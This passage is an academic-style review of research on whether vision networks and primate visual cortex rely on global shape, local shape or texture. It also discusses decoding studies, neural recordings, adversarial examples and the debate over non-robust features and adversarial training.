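DINOv2, SigLIP, its successor SigLIP2 and EVA-CLIP had the highest scores in the 2025 study. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) also found that transformers trained without labels or with captions scored highest. It reports that convolutional networks and transformers trained on labels fail the anagrams even when they are equally accurate on ordinary images.

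CLIP, which also learned from captions, kept most of its accuracy on finely shuffled photographs, much as people did. Networks of this kind seem to use the arrangement of an object's parts only when the parts alone are not enough to recognise it.

Self-attention could explain the high scores, because it connects distant patches directly. Doshi and colleagues tested this in DINOv2 by restricting self-attention in one layer at a time. The score fell sharply when each patch could draw only on patches within one or two steps, especially in the middle layers, but hardly changed when each patch could draw only on those further away. ViT-B/16, which scored lower, depended less on distant patches. The researchers concluded that long-range connections in the middle layers make high scores possible.

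The two restrictions were very unequal, however. DINOv2 divides an image into 256 patches, and at most 13 of them lie within two steps of any patch, counting the patch itself. Keeping only the short-range connections therefore removed about 95% of all connections, while keeping only the long-range ones removed about 5%. "Long-range" also included fairly short distances. A patch three steps away counted as distant, although it is only 42 pixels away and a single anagram piece is 64 pixels wide. The experiment shows that very short connections are not enough, but not that the network has to compare opposite ends of an animal.

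The researchers also compared the activity that different pictures produced in each layer. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces produced more similar activity than two wolves made from different pieces. Similarity between members of the same category began to appear just past the middle of the network, and by the later layers the two wolves produced more similar activity than the wolf and the elephant. In ResNet-50, the pictures with shared pieces produced more similar activity through the final layer.

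A second proposal concerns position. Self-attention does not use a patch's position, so a transformer adds a position code to each patch's list at the start. Wen and colleagues trained a small network to work out each patch's position from its list in deeper layers. This became much harder with depth in a transformer trained on labels, but stayed easy in the masked autoencoder. *When Models See Wholes* likewise reports that in networks with high configural shape scores, position information survives into the deeper layers, while each patch's list comes to reflect the patch's surroundings.

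This is plausible because a network cannot use the arrangement of parts after it has lost the information about their positions. But keeping that information is probably not enough. The masked autoencoder kept it and did best in Wen and colleagues' test, but Doshi and colleagues, who also tested networks of this type, do not name them among the best at anagrams. The copies they tested had been trained further on labels, which may have weakened the position information.

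Larger and more varied training data are another possible explanation. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested how well people and models recognize objects whose outlines have been broken into fragments. People identified half of the objects when only 35% of the fragments remained, while most models were barely above chance even after the researchers had adapted their final stage to the task. Larger models trained on more data did better, and GPT-4o, OpenAI's multimodal model of 2024, performed almost exactly like people. The comparison covered 50 people and over a thousand models, so the trend does not depend on a few unusual networks.

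The fragments were either short lines that followed the outline or dots that marked only positions along it. Models trained on more data gained more from lines than from dots, which suggests that they had learned to join pieces of contour that point towards each other. This is an important step towards recognising a whole outline, but it can still involve only neighbouring pieces.

The kind of experience may matter as well as the amount. *Computational origins of shape perception* trained general-purpose networks on the visual experience of human adults and newborn chicks, then removed one kind of experience at a time. It concluded that shape learning depends on seeing varied views that follow one another in time. DINOv2 learned from still images rather than such sequences, but it was trained to produce similar outputs for different crops of the same picture. This may serve a similar purpose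 by rewarding whatever stays the same across views.

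## Shape and texture signals inside networks and in the brain

A network that labels an image of a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" may still carry information about the cat's shape in its internal activity. To look for this information, researchers freeze the network's weights and train a simple classifier, called a decoder, to identify each image's shape or texture from one layer's activity. The decoder usually scores each category by a weighted sum of the activities, as the network's own last layer does. If the decoder does better than chance on images it was not trained on, the information is available in that layer.

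Shape can be decodable from a layer even when the network's output follows texture. Take a hypothetical layer with two units. One unit's activity, $s$, is 1 for a cat's shape and −1 for an elephant's. The other's, $t$, is 1 for cat fur and −1 for elephant skin. The network outputs "cat" when $0.2s + t$ is above zero and "elephant" otherwise. For a cat with elephant skin, the sum is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so the output is "elephant". For an elephant with cat fur, it is −0.2 + 1 = 0.8, so the output is "cat". The output follows texture in both cases, but a decoder that uses only $s$ identifies the shape correctly every time.

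### Decoding shape from texture-biased networks

Hermann and colleagues trained decoders on the cue-conflict images, using an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 trained on centre crops of ImageNet images. With 16 categories, chance accuracy is 6.25%. The last two columns show the networks' own classifications of the same kind of image.

| | Shape decoded | Texture decoded | Network answers by shape | Network answers by texture |
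|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, last convolutional layer | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50, last convolutional layer | 66.2% | 80.9% | 15.7% | 44.9% |

The decoders identified the shape about four times as often as either network did. Part of that gap arose because the decoders were trained on cue-conflict images and the networks were not.

The researchers' split of the images probably also favoured shape. In each split they held back one of the ten photographs and one of the three textures in every category. About 40% of the images went into the test set, which is the expected share if it contained every image with a held-back photograph or texture. If so, only a quarter of the test images took their shape from an unfamiliar photograph, while five-sixths had an unfamiliar texture. The shape decoder could often succeed by matching an outline it had already seen, so AlexNet's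 higher score for shape is weak evidence that shape is the stronger signal.

Hermann and colleagues got a different result from a stricter test. They classified each image by its five nearest neighbours in a layer's activity, leaving out all images made from the same photograph or the same texture image. In the next-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, the neighbours matched the texture for 60.5% of images and the shape for 4.3%. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the figures were 12.6% and 10.2%, and most images had neighbours that matched neither. Training a decoder can pick out the few directions in the activity that carry shape, whereas nearest neighbours reflect whatever varies most, which in ResNet-50 is evidently texture.

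### Where shape loses its influence

Shape became harder to decode in AlexNet's fully connected layers, while texture became easier. In ResNet-50, shape accuracy fell at the step that averages each filter's output over all positions. Hermann and colleagues concluded that the classification layers remove shape information. That is plausible for the averaging step, which discards position, but averaging also leaves the decoder with far fewer numbers to work from, which could also lower accuracy.

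However, the last layers' removal of shape information can't be the main reason for the texture bias. In another experiment, the researchers skipped AlexNet's fully connected layers and trained a linear classifier to predict ImageNet labels from the last convolutional layer, where shape is easy to decode. Its shape bias was 33.2%, compared with 29.8% for the full network. Although shape was available to the classifier, learning the ImageNet labels still led it to give texture more weight, as in the two-unit example. The later layers seem to add only a little to that preference.

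### What training does to a cue the network doesn't need

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, compared network layers before and after training on artificial images, each with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. A decoder could identify all three cues at above-chance accuracy from the upper layers of untrained networks, with colour the easiest and texture the hardest. For Navon figures, a decoder using the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet could identify either the large letter or the small ones more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. Random filters preserve much of the information in an image, so decoding scores from trained networks need to be compared with scores from untrained ones.

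Training on one cue made that cue easier to decode and the others harder, though they could still be decoded above chance. When two cues each predicted the label perfectly, training still made one easier to decode and sometimes made the other harder. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, which matched how easily each cue could be decoded before training. Networks trained on ImageNet favour texture over shape, so this result is further evidence that the preference depends on the images.

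A further experiment used lists of zeros and ones instead of pictures, and a small fully connected network. One feature was easy to extract, and the other was hard because the network had to combine several inputs to detect it. The hard feature predicted the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature once that feature predicted the label 80% of the time. A decoder could recover the easy feature even when it was useless for the task, but could reliably recover the hard one only when the network was using it.

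Global shape is probably closer to the hard feature, since it depends on how the parts are arranged, which can't be determined from any single part. If so, decoding simpler kinds of shape from a network trained on ImageNet does not show that the network also represents global shape without using it.

### Recovering an object's outline

A category decoder, like many behavioural tests, can succeed using only local shape, such as the shape of a cat's ear. To test for the whole silhouette, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, froze a network and trained a read-out of one or three small convolutional layers to mark which pixels belonged to an object. They trained a separate read-out to assign every pixel a class, such as "horse". The score is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over classes. For example,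 two 100-pixel regions that share 80 pixels score 80/120, or 67%.

| ResNet-50, three-layer read-out | Object or background | Class of each pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, frozen | 58.0% | 6.0% |
| Trained on ImageNet, frozen | 79.8% | 61.6% |
| Whole network trained on the task | 82.2% | 68.1% |

The frozen ImageNet network did nearly as well as one trained for the task. Islam and colleagues took this to mean that it contains almost all the shape information the task needs. But the read-out can produce a silhouette by classifying one patch at a time, marking fur as object and grass as background, without recovering the form as a whole.

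Their own results give this explanation some support. On repainted photographs, the ImageNet network scored only 45.7% for silhouettes and 8.5% for classes, while a network trained on repainted images scored 60.3% and 26.4%. The ImageNet network's silhouettes seem to have depended heavily on natural surfaces, though unfamiliar images may account for some of the drop.

Islam and colleagues also compared the five stages of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, using a one-layer read-out.

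| Stage | Object or background | Class of each pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.7% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 52.7% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 59.6% | 10.9% |
| 4 | 70.8% | 33.9% |
| 5 | 70.6% | 50.9% |

The paper describes the early stages as holding a surprising amount of shape information. Yet the same read-out scored 48.0% from the last layer of an untrained network, so the figure for stage 1 is unremarkable. In the last two stages, the silhouette was no easier to recover from stage 5 than from stage 4, while the classes became much easier to recover, so the network locates the object first and connects the location to a label later.

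To estimate how much of each layer is devoted to each cue, the researchers used pairs of images that shared only a shape (one photograph repainted with two textures) or only a texture (two photographs from different categories repainted with the same texture). If a unit's activity is $z^a$ for one member of a pair and $z^b$ for the other, its correlation over many pairs is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Cov}(z^a, z^b)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(z^a)\,\text{Var}(z^b)}}$$

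If a unit tracks shape, its responses to pairs of images that share a shape should be highly correlated. Adding up the correlations and converting the totals to shares attributed 17.0% of ResNet-50's last stage to shape and 33.8% to texture. Training on repainted images raised the shape share to 26.2% and lowered the texture share to 23.3%. Nearly all of the change occurred in the last two stages.

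These shares are hard to take literally and are more informative for comparing networks. BagNet-9, which responds only to patches 9 pixels wide, still received 13.5% for shape. Either most of what the method counts as shape fits into a tiny patch, or the formula assigns a sizeable share by default (it can never assign a cue zero).

None of these experiments shows that a network uses the shape information found in it. Showing this would require changing the shape signal inside the network and seeing whether the network's own answer changes. Islam and colleagues came closest when they kept only the units most specific to shape or to texture. Segmentation was better with texture units in the ordinary network and with shape units in the network trained on repainted images. But they trained a new read-out each time, so the result shows what a read-out can extract, not how the original network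 reaches its labels.

### Scrambled objects in human visual cortex

The difference between the information a system contains and the information its output reflects also matters when comparing networks with people. In *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022) studied category-selective regions, which are brain areas that respond most to particular kinds of things, such as faces. If these regions underlie object perception, they should distinguish a natural photograph from a synthesised image with similar features in a scrambled arrangement.

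People easily picked out the natural photograph. Neither brain-imaging responses from category-selective regions nor the activity of convolutional networks trained on ImageNet could be used to do the same. The brain responses did distinguish images of different categories, so measurement noise alone does not explain the failure. Jagadeesh and Gardner concluded that the category-selective regions provide a set of complex, texture-like features and do not explicitly represent whole objects.

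People see the difference at once, so something in the brain must still register the arrangement. Fitting a read-out to particular images made the same responses more selective for the natural arrangement, so the regions seem to contain some of the necessary information. Jagadeesh (2022), in *Texture and object representation for human visual perception*, proposed that attention and the task at hand select and integrate the features. On this account, people and networks may differ more in how they use their features than in the features themselves.

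"Texture-like" here means insensitive to how features are arranged, and does not imply a preference for surfaces over outlines. Texture synthesis can leave an eye or a paw intact, so a region full of part detectors would also count as texture-like. The result fits Baker and colleagues' local contour hypothesis at least as well as it fits such a preference.

It also need not contradict the older finding that high-level visual regions respond more to intact objects than to scrambled ones, which *Differences in selectivity to natural images in early visual areas (V1–V3)* (Coggan, Allen and colleagues, 2017) takes as its starting point. The scrambled images in that study kept only low-level properties and lost the combinations of features typical of natural images. A detector for eyes would respond less to those images than to intact ones, because they contain no eyes, but it would respond about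 as much to images in which the eyes had only moved as to intact ones.

Features can reveal a good deal about an object's category even without their arrangement. In *Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization*, people could distinguish some categories using even the simplest texture versions of objects. They did best with broad categories, natural objects and colour. A region could therefore be selective for animals because it responds to the features animals tend to have. Those features may not account for all of the selectivity, since Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen (2016), in *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex*, found that shape and texture did not fully explain how visual cortex separates animate from inanimate things.

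The insensitivity to scrambling may be more limited than it appears. Each brain-imaging measurement pools the activity of many neurons, so neurons that prefer different arrangements could cancel each other out. In a similar test by Wen and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 did about twice as well as guessing, so networks' insensitivity to scrambling depends on the images and the measure.

### Recordings from single neurons in monkeys

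*Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports electrode recordings, which avoid the pooling problem, from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of the object-recognition pathway. The researchers used unfamiliar objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently. Neurons responded reliably to both shape and texture, but texture was easier to decode. When the researchers used the neural activity to choose which of two images matched a sample, the matches followed texture more than shape, to about the same degree as in networks. They suggested that the preference for shape in perception arises from further processing, perhaps in areas that receive signals from the inferior temporal cortex.

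That inference assumes that monkeys see roughly as people do, and they may not. *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision* tested macaques' own choices. The macaques recognised 80% to 89% of shapes when the texture did not conflict, but only 14% of elephant shapes with chair textures. Results varied a lot between pairings. If monkeys often go by texture, the texture-biased activity in their cortex may match their behaviour, which would leave no gap for later processing to explain. The human experiment does not have this problem, because both the judgements and the brain responses came from people.

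Kim, Bair and Pasupathy (2019), in *Neural coding for shape and texture in macaque area V4*, recorded from neurons at an earlier stage, area V4, in two macaques. The neurons formed a continuum, from those tuned strongly to the curvature of an outline to those tuned strongly to texture, rather than two separate groups. A region can thus carry both cues, and whether it looks texture-like depends partly on how an experimenter combines its neurons' responses.

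The 2026 study *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* used an optimiser to adjust the input to an image generator and find pictures that a neuron responded to strongly. One generator, DeePSim, tended to produce texture-like pictures, and the other, BigGAN, produced more object-like ones. The advantage in evoking strong responses shifted gradually towards BigGAN at later stages of the pathway. This seems to be evidence against a purely texture-like code, though the generators also differ in architecture and training, as the researchers acknowledge. An object-like picture also contains natural parts as well as a natural arrangement, so a neuron could be responding to the parts alone.

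Lieber (2025), in *Selectivity of neurons in macaque V4 for object and texture images*, describes a cleaner design for this purpose, with images that change gradually from objects into textures made by a single algorithm. But the recordings come from V4, so they are better evidence of where sensitivity to objects begins than of what later regions do with it.

### Similar representations and different answers

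If visual cortex is largely texture-like, a network could predict its activity well without using global shape. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) argues that this is what happens, and notes that better object recognition does not reliably improve a network's predictions of neural responses. Many researchers have treated success at predicting brain activity as a sign that networks and brains recognise objects in the same way. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) found that networks with quite different designs predicted human visual cortex equally well once trained and fitted to the brain data. Prediction scores are evidently a poor guide to the differences in behaviour that the cue-conflict images revealed.

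Scores of this kind can mislead in other ways. One common method, representational similarity analysis, measures how much a system's activity differs between each pair of images, then correlates those differences between two systems. Hermann and Lampinen applied it to their own networks, so they knew which features each had been trained to report. A network trained to report both the easy and the hard feature scored as very similar to one trained to report only the easy feature. By analogy, a brain that used texture and global shape could score as very similar to a network that used only texture. Low scores can also mislead. Two networks trained on the same texture task had a similarity of 0.41, less than the 0.62 between two untrained networks.

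Networks and the brain both carry texture signals, but *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* argues that networks' descriptions of texture do not closely match how people perceive it.

People recognise objects by overall form in tests that ordinary convolutional networks fail, and the evidence from the brain doesn't change that, whatever their cortex has in common with those networks. But it weakens the inference that people and networks use different visual features because they give different answers. In the two-unit layer, the rule $0.2s + t$ gives the network's answer, "elephant", for a cat with elephant skin, while the rule $s + 0.2t$ applied to the same activity gives a person's answer, "cat".

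A new read-out alone is less likely to make an ordinary network recognise objects as people do. Adapting the final stage did little for most models on fragmented outlines, and retraining seems to have brought out only coarse local features in Baker and colleagues' AlexNet. A different weighting can bring out shape that a network already represents, but these networks may never have learned to represent the arrangement of a whole object well enough.

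## Adversarial examples and the features networks use

A network may label a photograph of a dog correctly but label a slightly altered copy "ostrich", even though people cannot tell the two pictures apart. Baker and colleagues cited such cases in 2018 as a reason to doubt that networks use global shape. Later work on these cases suggests that networks also use features that are neither shape nor texture as people see them.

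### Altered photographs and meaningless images

An adversarial example is an image $x + d$, made by adding a small change $d$ to an ordinary image $x$, that receives a different label from $x$. If $f(x)$ is the network's label for $x$, then

$$f(x + d) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert d \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small. Researchers mostly measure the size of the change in one of two ways. The $L_\infty$ size is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $L_2$ size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing four pixel values by 0.1 each gives an $L_\infty$ size of 0.1 and an $L_2$ size of 0.2.

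Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered a varied set of photographs until AlexNet labelled all of them "ostrich". The typical change to a pixel value over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), less than two of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Changes computed for one network often fooled others too.

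In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) generated images with an evolutionary algorithm instead of starting from photographs. The algorithm makes many variants of an image, keeps those to which the network gives the highest probability for a chosen label, and repeats the process. The resulting pictures looked meaningless to people, but the networks labelled them with great confidence. These pictures do not fit the definition above because they do not resemble an original image.

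### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that small changes have large effects because a network adds up so many of them. Suppose a score is simply a weighted sum of the pixel values. Adding $d$ shifts the score by $\sum_i w_i d_i$. An attacker who may move each value by at most $\varepsilon$ does best by moving it up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative, which gives

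$$\sum_i w_i d_i = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

A colour image 224 pixels wide and high has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If the weights have an average absolute size of 0.01 and each value changes by one brightness step, or 1/255, in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the wrong label's score rises by that much relative to the right label's, the ratio of the wrong label's probability to the right label's grows by a factor of $e^{5.9}$, or about 365. A right label that was 99 times as probable as the wrong one would become less than a third as probable.

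The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. If every weight had a size of 0.01 and each value moved up or down at random, most of the shifts would cancel, and the typical total would be 0.01 × √150,528 / 255, or about 0.015. Random noise is therefore harmless even at a strength where a computed change is harmful.

A real network behaves much like a weighted sum when the changes to its input are very small. The attacker calculates how a slight change in each pixel would affect the error and uses those sensitivities in place of the weights. Projected gradient descent, the usual method, repeats this in several small steps, recalculating the sensitivities after each one and trimming the total change whenever it exceeds the limit.

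The linear account explains how an invisible change to an image can shift a score so much, but not what the weights respond to in ordinary photographs or why a change computed for one network can make another with different weights misclassify the image.

### What a changed label shows about shape

Szegedy and colleagues' alterations to photographs changed the labels networks gave them but not the object's outline. Baker and colleagues inferred that networks probably do not use global shape to recognise objects. They also suggested that shape might be "neither sufficient nor necessary" for recognition, based on Nguyen and colleagues' images and a study in which networks performed above chance on photographs with the object removed.

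If a network's label changes while the outline stays the same, the outline alone doesn't determine the label, but the network may still use it. In a hypothetical network, a dog's outline might give "dog" a lead of 3 points over "ostrich", and its fur might add 1 more. A change that moves the scores by 5.9 points in favour of "ostrich" would reverse the decision, even though shape supplied three-quarters of the lead on ordinary photographs. Without the outline, a much smaller change would have been enough.

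The inference would also rule out every other visible cue. The dog's fur and colours and the grass behind it look the same after the change, just as its outline does. If that meant the network did not use the outline, it would also mean the network did not use the fur, the colours or the grass.

Adversarial attacks also alter the input to the units that respond to outlines, even when the outline looks the same to a person. A network that classified entirely by its own estimate of shape could therefore change its answer because the attack had disturbed that estimate. The changed label alone is not enough to tell whether this happened or some other feature outweighed shape.

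Nguyen and colleagues' images support a different conclusion, that a network can label an image confidently even when it contains no object's shape. This happens partly because the probabilities of the 1,000 labels must add up to 100%, with no option for "none of these". If a meaningless pattern happens to raise one label's score well above the rest, that label gets a probability close to 100%. Confident labels on such images are weak evidence of what a network does when a shape is present.

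Baker and colleagues recognised that such cases raise the latency problem, which is the gap between the information available to a network and the information it uses. They gave this problem as a reason for running more systematic tests.

### Learning from wrongly labelled images

Researchers can learn more about a network's features by using adversarial examples as training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial changes to an image work by altering patterns that people cannot see but that predict the label in ordinary photographs.

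They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree in sign with the label, so that the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image:

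$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{d} \; y \cdot f(x + d)\right] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this test is a non-robust feature. For example, a feature with an average agreement of 0.8 with the label is robust if an attacker can lower that agreement by only 0.1. A feature with an average agreement of 0.3 is non-robust if an attacker can lower it by 2. The second feature helps to classify ordinary images, but under attack it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both.

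To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which the labels looked wrong. For each image, they chose a target class, altered the image slightly so that an ordinary network gave it the target's label, and relabelled it to match. A picture that still obviously showed a dog might now have the label "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch only on these images and tested it on ordinary images with their correct labels. One version of the training set used random targets, and the other used a fixed rule, so that every dog became a "cat", every cat became a "deer" and so on. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images. CIFAR-10 contains tiny photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones.

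| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correctly labelled | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. A network that learned only from what people can see in those images would call an ordinary dog "cat" and get almost everything wrong. This one classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Only the adversarial changes to the training images pointed to the correct class, so those changes must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of that class.

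In the reverse experiment, the researchers tried to remove non-robust features from the training images. For each photograph, they adjusted an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activity as the photograph in the next-to-last layer of a network trained to resist attacks. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way classified ordinary photographs accurately and resisted attacks fairly well. When they used an ordinary network to build the images, the new network had good accuracy but almost no resistance. Vulnerability therefore depends on the training images as well as on the architecture and the number of inputs.

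Shared features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images altered to fool a ResNet-50, with target labels set by the fixed rule. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinary networks of that architecture.

### Objections to the experiment

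In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published six replies, several of which offered other explanations. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that an adversarial change can also shift a robust feature slightly. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack moves it by 0.1 towards the target class. With random labels, half of the images labelled "cat" are cats, at 1.1, and half are dogs, at −0.9, so the feature averages 0.1. For images labelled "dog", it averages −0.1. A network could learn from this weak but correct signal without using any non-robust feature.

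Goh measured the effect with ten features that he could prove were robust. A simple classifier that used only these features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the randomly relabelled images. He compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so robust features may account for more of it than his comparison suggests. With labels set by the fixed rule, the same classifier reached only 6.8%, which is below chance, as expected if the robust features pointed to the wrong class. The objection therefore does not undermine the result for the fixed rule.

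*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that networks can learn from wrong labels without adversarial changes to the images. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, had it label all 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it labelled wrongly. A new network trained on these unaltered images and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on ordinary test images. Wallace explained this by proposing that the wrong labels leak information about the first network, which the second partly recovers.

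That explanation seems right, but it is less of an alternative than it appears. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that the second network must recover features that work on ordinary images, or it would not classify them correctly. They suggest that the first network might call a horse on grass a "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs. A second network trained on that mistake would learn the same association, which is often correct. But a green background is easy to see, so Wallace's experiment shows that networks can learn useful features from mistakes but not that those features are imperceptible.

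The strongest evidence that some adversarial examples are mere errors comes from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran searched for changes that would fool one network while ten others, trained on the same images from different random starting weights, still gave the right label. This steers the search away from features that the networks share. He then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, moving every image to the next class in the list.

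| | Fools the original network | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy after relabelling experiment | Answers with the next class instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial changes | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Changes designed to fool one network | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The changes almost always fooled the network they were designed for but hardly ever fooled a new one. A network trained on the altered images learned only the false rule that the visible objects suggested. The changes evidently contained almost nothing that helps classify ordinary images.

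The table also shows that even with standard changes, the new network followed the visible objects more often than the adversarial patterns. Engstrom and colleagues say that their networks did the opposite. When Nakkiran limited the $L_2$ size of the changes instead of the $L_\infty$ size, his network also followed the patterns more often, at 33.2% against 27.3% for the objects. Which kind of feature a network learns more readily seems to depend on the details of the attack.

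Nakkiran also built a task in which the images had no fragile features for a network to learn. Each image was entirely black or entirely white apart from slight noise, and 10% had the wrong label. A simple rule could have classified them correctly even after changes as large as 0.9. But a network trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels gave a different answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. A network trained for only a single pass through the data was robust.

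Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never ruled out adversarial examples that are errors, and a footnote in the original paper does allow for other causes. They argued that fixing such errors would not remove the vulnerability, because useful non-robust features would remain. Evidently some adversarial examples are errors and others exploit useful non-robust features. Researchers cannot tell which kind they have from a changed label on one network, so they have to check whether the change to the image transfers to other networks or whether a new network can learn something useful from it.

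### Non-robust features, texture and local shape

The discussion in *Distill* gives some support to the idea that non-robust features are the textures that networks seemed to prefer in cue-conflict images. Much of the surface texture in a photograph is fine detail, and networks trained on photographs filtered to leave only the finest detail, which look plain grey to people, reached 50% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed this as another case of networks learning from patterns that mean nothing to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss such features because their eyesight is less acute, or because they cannot grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image.

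Whether a feature is robust is a separate question from whether it is a texture. Robustness depends on how far a small change to the image can shift the feature, and a feature is a texture if statistics that ignore position can describe it. Changing each pixel by at most 0.01 would barely alter a zebra's stripes that alternate between 0.1 and 0.9 in brightness, but it could erase a faint weave that alternates between 0.500 and 0.510. Local shape can also be robust or non-robust, and some features are neither texture nor shape.

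| | A small change hardly affects it | A small change can erase or reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | A zebra's stripes | A very faint weave in cloth |
| Local shape | A dark handle against a white wall | An edge between two nearly equal greys |
| Neither | A green background | A slight brightening towards one side of the image |

These are possible examples of features, but no one has found them in a network. Ilyas and colleagues did not sort their non-robust features into shapes and textures.

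A feature in their sense is also something the network computes, not a part of the object. Nakkiran objects that for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust one with the same values on all ordinary images. For example, two networks might both respond to a zebra's stripes, but a tiny change to the image might alter only one network's response, because the two measure the stripes differently.

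The relabelling experiment therefore isn't evidence that networks prefer texture in particular. It matters to the dispute over shape because it adds another possible explanation for their errors. A network that mislabels a picture with an intact outline may be following surface texture or small contours, but it may also be following a useful pattern that people wouldn't call either.

### Does training against attacks increase the use of shape?

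Adversarial training replaces ordinary training images with adversarial examples that keep their correct labels. For each image $x$ with label $y$, the procedure looks for the permitted change that most increases the network's error $L$, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the error on the altered image:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert d \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + d, y) \right]$$

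This discourages the network from using non-robust features. If many of them are fine textures, the network should depend more on coarser cues, including shape.

*Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Tianyuan Zhang and Zhanxing Zhu, reports this shift. They trained ResNet-18s on Caltech-256 and Tiny ImageNet, then repainted the test photographs in the styles of paintings. Of the Caltech-256 photographs it had classified correctly before repainting, the ordinary network still recognised 16.8%, while nine adversarially trained networks recognised between 19.8% and 22.5% of theirs. The gain was larger on Tiny ImageNet, from 7.3% to between 15.1% and 21.1%. The adversarially trained networks' lower accuracy on the original photographs does not explain the gains, because an ordinary network whose training stopped early did no better than the fully trained one.

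Their test with filtered photographs gave a more striking result. When only coarse detail remained, accuracy on Caltech-256 was 71.1% for an adversarially trained network and 15.8% for the ordinary one. When only fine detail remained, the figures were 3.6% and 16.5% respectively. Zhang and Zhu treat coarse detail as mostly shape and fine detail as mostly texture. This is only roughly true because a blurred photograph keeps large patches of colour and broad markings, and a sharp contour contains a lot of fine detail. The type of attack used in training also matters. One network was trained against attacks that bend the image slightly instead of altering its pixel values. Its sensitivity maps differed from those of the other adversarially trained networks about as much as an ordinary network's did.

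Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, measured shape bias with the cue-conflict images. Adversarial training raised it from 26.4% to 65.3% in AlexNet, from 25.1% to 65.6% in GoogLeNet and from 22.2% to 70.4% in ResNet-50. They also tested the networks on altered versions of photographs that both the standard and the adversarially trained version of an architecture had originally classified correctly. The results for ResNet-50 were as follows.

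| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| All ImageNet test photographs | 76.1% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial examples | 0.4% | 36.1% |
| Shuffled tiles | 58.0% | 34.5% |
| Repainted photographs | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| Photographs in pure black and white | 17.0% | 53.9% |
| Silhouettes | 4.0% | 22.3% |

The network's accuracy rose on silhouettes and black-and-white images, so it became better at recognising objects with little or no texture, at least among photographs it could already classify. A ratio comparing shape with texture could have risen merely because the network got worse at using texture. The evidence from repainted photographs is weaker. Chen and colleagues say that adversarially trained networks did better on all the images with altered or missing texture, but their GoogLeNet's accuracy on repainted photographs fell from 13.7% to 12.5%.

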